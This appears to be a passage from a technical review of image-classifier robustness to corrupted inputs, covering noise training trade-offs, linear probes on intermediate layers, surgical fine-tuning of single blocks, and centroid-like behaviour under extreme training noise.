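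Human accuracy is also only a lower bound on the class information left in an image, because people overlook information too. Robert Geirhos and co-workers compared people with networks in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). People were more robust than ordinary networks to nearly all the distortions tested, but networks trained on a particular distortion did better on it than people. The class information may therefore still be there when people can't recognise an image. An upper bound would require showing that images of different classes become indistinguishable, and low scores from any number of classifiers can't show that.

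### What noise training costs on clean images

Siedel and colleagues' network trained with a noise limit of 0.106 lost 5.6 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, and the one trained with a limit of 0.05 lost 1.3. Training with very weak noise, limited to 0.01, raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 91.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The images contain enough information for a classifier to handle noise without losing accuracy on clean images. It could first judge how noisy an image is and then apply the rule that suits that level. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network lost only 2.6 points on clean images, although its training noise reached a σ of 0.1. That noise varied in strength, whereas uniform noise with a fixed limit has almost the same total strength in every image. Training on some nearly clean images may have limited the loss. Training on noise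 can also reduce accuracy on other corruptions, such as fog.

### Distances between classes in pixel space

Siedel and colleagues also found that any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one of their 3,072 values. If noise changes every value by less than half of this, 0.106, two images from different classes can never produce the same noisy copy. There must therefore be a rule that classifies every noisy copy of all 60,000 images correctly. Siedel and colleagues take this argument from Yang and co-workers and use it to treat any loss of accuracy from noise within this limit as avoidable.

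The argument has two gaps. First, it guarantees a perfect rule only for known images, which a program could identify by looking them up. Noise could still make it harder to recognise the class of a new image, even if no two known images become identical. Second, the guarantee doesn't cover Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. At severity 5, about eight values per image change by more than 0.3 before clipping.

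The distance isn't a practical threshold either. The clean-trained network had already lost 15 points at a limit of 0.07, and Siedel and colleagues saw no sudden change around 0.106.

### Linear probes on corrupted features

No study appears to have measured probe accuracy, which estimates P(s), on CIFAR-10-C at every severity. Uselis and Oh (2025) measured it at severity 5 in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They froze networks trained on clean images, then trained a linear probe on each layer using half of the images with a given corruption and tested it on the other half. They also tried probes with one hidden layer of 512 units, which can find boundaries that aren't flat. The table gives average accuracies.

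| Layer | ResNet-18, linear | ResNet-18, hidden layer | Transformer, linear | Transformer, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features for the last layer | 70.3% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 74.5% |
| One layer earlier | 70.8% | 71.3% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Two layers earlier | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Three layers earlier | 74.6% | 75.1% | 73.5% | 75.5% |

In the ResNet-18, a probe on the features two layers earlier beats one on the final features by more than 5 points. Adding a hidden layer to the final probe gains less than a point, so the final features don't seem to hold the missing information in a form that a slightly more flexible classifier could use. The earlier layer has 4,096 numbers and the final one 512, which might favour the earlier probe, but the earlier layer still led by 74.6% to 69.9% when Uselis and Oh compressed every layer to 512.

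On clean images, probes did best at or near the end of the network. The later layers therefore seem to bring out what separates clean classes and discard some of what would help classify corrupted images. Even on corrupted images, the classes were most compact in the final features, so a probe doesn't necessarily recover the most class information from the layer where the classes are most compact.

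Comparing P with O requires the original last layer's accuracy on the same images. A linear classifier trained on the same features of clean images is a fair substitute. Uselis and Oh found that such classifiers were 2 to 5 points more accurate in every model when they used the best layer instead of the last, and the transformer's best layer reached about 71%. Its final features must therefore have given 66% to 69%, compared with 74.7% for the probe trained on corrupted images. The last layer's misreading thus accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of this transformer's errors at severity 5.

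This estimate is rough. Each probe had only 5,000 training images, which probably lowered its accuracy, but Uselis and Oh chose the probes' settings using the test images, which raised it. Each probe also handled only one corruption, and a single new last layer for all corruptions would probably be less accurate.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argued in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that ordinary training already learns good enough features, and that retraining the last layer on a little data from the new setting gives excellent results. Their argument was about changes in the data generally. For corrupted images, the ResNet-18 results suggest that retraining the last layer isn't enough.

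### Retuning one block at a time

A network can also be repaired by retraining layers before the last one. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) started with a ResNet-26 trained on clean images. This network has three blocks of convolutional layers and a last layer. For each of 14 corruptions, they trained a copy of it further on 1,000 labelled images with that corruption at severity 5, changing either all the weights or those of a single part. They then tested each copy on other images with the same corruption. The table also gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with 5,000 labelled images per corruption.

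| Weights retuned | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 18.2% |
| All | 79.9% | 50.7% |
| Best single part | 82.8% | 51.6% |

The best part to retune was the first block. The ResNet-26's 82.8% accuracy is another lower bound on A(5), so at least 30 of the original 47 points of error were avoidable. Even with their clean-trained weights unchanged, the later blocks and the last layer can classify most of these images if the first block gives them suitable inputs.

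Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern without labels, using MEMO, which adjusts the network so that its predictions for altered copies of a test image are confident and consistent. On ten CIFAR-10-C corruptions, accuracy was 67.8% without adaptation, 69.7% when MEMO adjusted all the weights and 75.4% when it adjusted only the first layer, with changes carried over from one image to the next. Adjusting only the last layer left accuracy at 67.8%.

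A simple theorem shows why the first layer can be the right place. Suppose a two-layer network computes v · φ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, φ is the ReLU and v holds the last layer's weights. If a corruption multiplies every image by an invertible matrix M, replacing B with BM⁻¹ gives

v · φ(BM⁻¹Mx) = v · φ(Bx)

which is exactly the clean output. Changing v may not help. If M reverses the sign of every value and all the first layer's clean responses were positive, the ReLU now sets every response to zero, and no last layer can recover the class. The theorem covers some forms of blur, but random noise isn't an invertible matrix, so no first layer can undo it exactly.

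Retuning all the weights did worse probably because 1,000 images are too few to adjust them all reliably. The first block's advantage shrank as the number of images grew. But having few weights to adjust can't be the whole explanation, because the last layer has fewer still. Lee and colleagues also tested a case where the last layer was clearly the right part to retune. They left the images unchanged and reversed the numbering of the classes, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. Retuning the last layer then gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for retuning everything.

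### Where a repair works and where the fault lies

The inference that the fault lies in the early layers may be wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of inference by adding noise to the weights of one part of a trained ResNet-26 and then retuning one part at a time on clean images.

| Part retuned | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
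| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |

When a block was damaged, retuning that block worked far better than retuning any other. But when the last layer was damaged, retuning block 3 worked just as well as retuning the last layer itself. That result doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the damaged part is the best one to retune. Someone who tried only block 3 would have wrongly concluded that the damage was there.

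Corrupted images also make it hard to identify which layer is at fault, because they don't damage any weights. Suppose an early layer passes on a shift of 1 and a later layer multiplies it by 5. Subtracting 1 after the early layer or 5 after the later one would correct the output, so either layer could be considered the source of the error. An early repair takes effect before later ReLUs discard information, so it can succeed even when a later layer is unusually sensitive.

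A failed repair in a late layer is more informative than a successful repair in an early one. If no new last layer, trained on plenty of labelled images, can restore the accuracy, the final features lack the class information in linear form, so it must have been lost earlier. The ResNet-18 probes suggest such an earlier loss. So does the finding that re-estimating normalisation statistics helps mainly in the early layers, though this is weaker evidence because it concerns where a repair works.

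Other attempts to rank layers are weaker evidence. *ADEPT* (2026) scores the parts of a ResNet-18 to decide which to retune on a given chip. For CIFAR-10-C, it ranks the last layer first on one type of hardware and second to last on another, so the ranking depends partly on the hardware. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used a diagnostic method to choose three of a network's seven layer groups, then retuned them to correct ordinary test errors. When it tested all 35 possible sets of three, the chosen set ranked only 11th, so a diagnostic can miss the best layers to retune. Lee and colleagues' result is more convincing because they compared every block.

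### Robust and fragile pathways

Some parts of an early layer may also pass on corruption more than others. *Suppress and Diversify* measures this for each pathway, meaning the computation that leads from the image to one channel of a layer. Its measure for a pathway p and a corrupted copy x′ of an image x is

D = ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

with both lengths normalised. A small D means that the channel responds almost as it did to the clean image. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the share of features with a small D fell from layer to layer, under both Gaussian noise and fog. This fits Uselis and Oh's finding that features near the end of a ResNet-18 react more to corruption than earlier ones.

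To test whether the difference matters, the researchers ranked the first stage's channels by average D, switched off either the more robust half or the more fragile half, and trained a new linear classifier on clean images. Accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted images when the network kept the robust half. This is evidence of a causal effect because the researchers changed the channels directly. But a smaller drop doesn't always mean higher accuracy on corrupted images. A channel that gives the same output for every image has a D of zero but no information about the class, and a network that only guesses is as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones.

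Early in training, the method keeps the more robust half of the first-stage filters and replaces the other half with shuffled and flipped copies of the robust ones. The table gives clean accuracy and the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, new method | mCE, ordinary | mCE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 74.5% | 76.7% | 72.4% |
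| WideResNet-50-2 | 78.3% | 76.3% | 71.7% | 68.5% |
| VGG-19 | 73.9% | 75.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4% | 71.6% | 86.2% | 84.9% |

*Suppress and Diversify* describes a consistent trade-off, in which suppressing fragile pathways removes detail that helps on clean images. That could be one reason why training on noise lowers accuracy on clean images. But VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 improved on both clean and corrupted images, so this method doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. None of these networks was trained on noise in the usual way, and the results are for ImageNet, so it is uncertain how far they apply to noise training on CIFAR-10.

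### Class averages under extreme noise

Training on extremely noisy images has a much clearer drawback, because a network can then learn little beyond the average image of each class. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small fully connected networks on three datasets of simple greyscale images, including MNIST digits. They replaced randomly chosen pixels in the training images with random noise, kept the labels correct, and tested on clean images. With 80% of the training pixels replaced, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three datasets, although people can hardly recognise images that noisy.

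Each training image then holds very little class information, but the noise largely cancels over thousands of images. Tahmassebpur and colleagues show that when p is close to 1, a very wide network gives class i the score

(1/d) Σ x(k) × [mean(i, k) − mean(k)], summing over all d pixels k

plus random variation. Here x(k) is pixel k of the test image, mean(i, k) is that pixel's average over the clean training images of class i, and mean(k) is its average over all classes. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

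The reason is that such a network's output is a weighted sum of the test image's similarities to the training images. When the training images are almost pure noise, the network has no basis for weighting one image of a class above another. The sum over a class therefore reduces to the similarity with the class average. The strength of this signal relative to the random variation grows as

(1 − p)² × d × N/C

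where N/C is the number of training images per class. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the surviving fraction halves, and the network needs four times as many images to compensate.

A classifier based on class averages would recognise photographs poorly, because averaging hundreds of photographs of frogs in different poses leaves only a blurred patch of colour. Borji and Lin averaged the CIFAR-10 training photographs in each class and used the results as templates, which were 28.7% accurate. A network trained on extreme noise would therefore lose most of its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

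The benchmark's noise is far from this extreme. In Tahmassebpur and colleagues' version with added noise, the ratio of noise to image is p/(1 − p). For CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the ratio is about 0.4, which gives a p of 0.29. Trained networks followed the class-average rule only when p was above about 0.9, so the rule can't explain why ordinary noise training lowers clean accuracy by a few points.

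A mismatch between training and test noise is a more likely explanation. For each level of test noise, Tahmassebpur and colleagues' networks did best when the training noise was about equally strong. Siedel and colleagues found a looser match, and training on somewhat weaker noise often worked best for strong test noise. In both studies, no single level of training noise was best for both clean and very noisy images.
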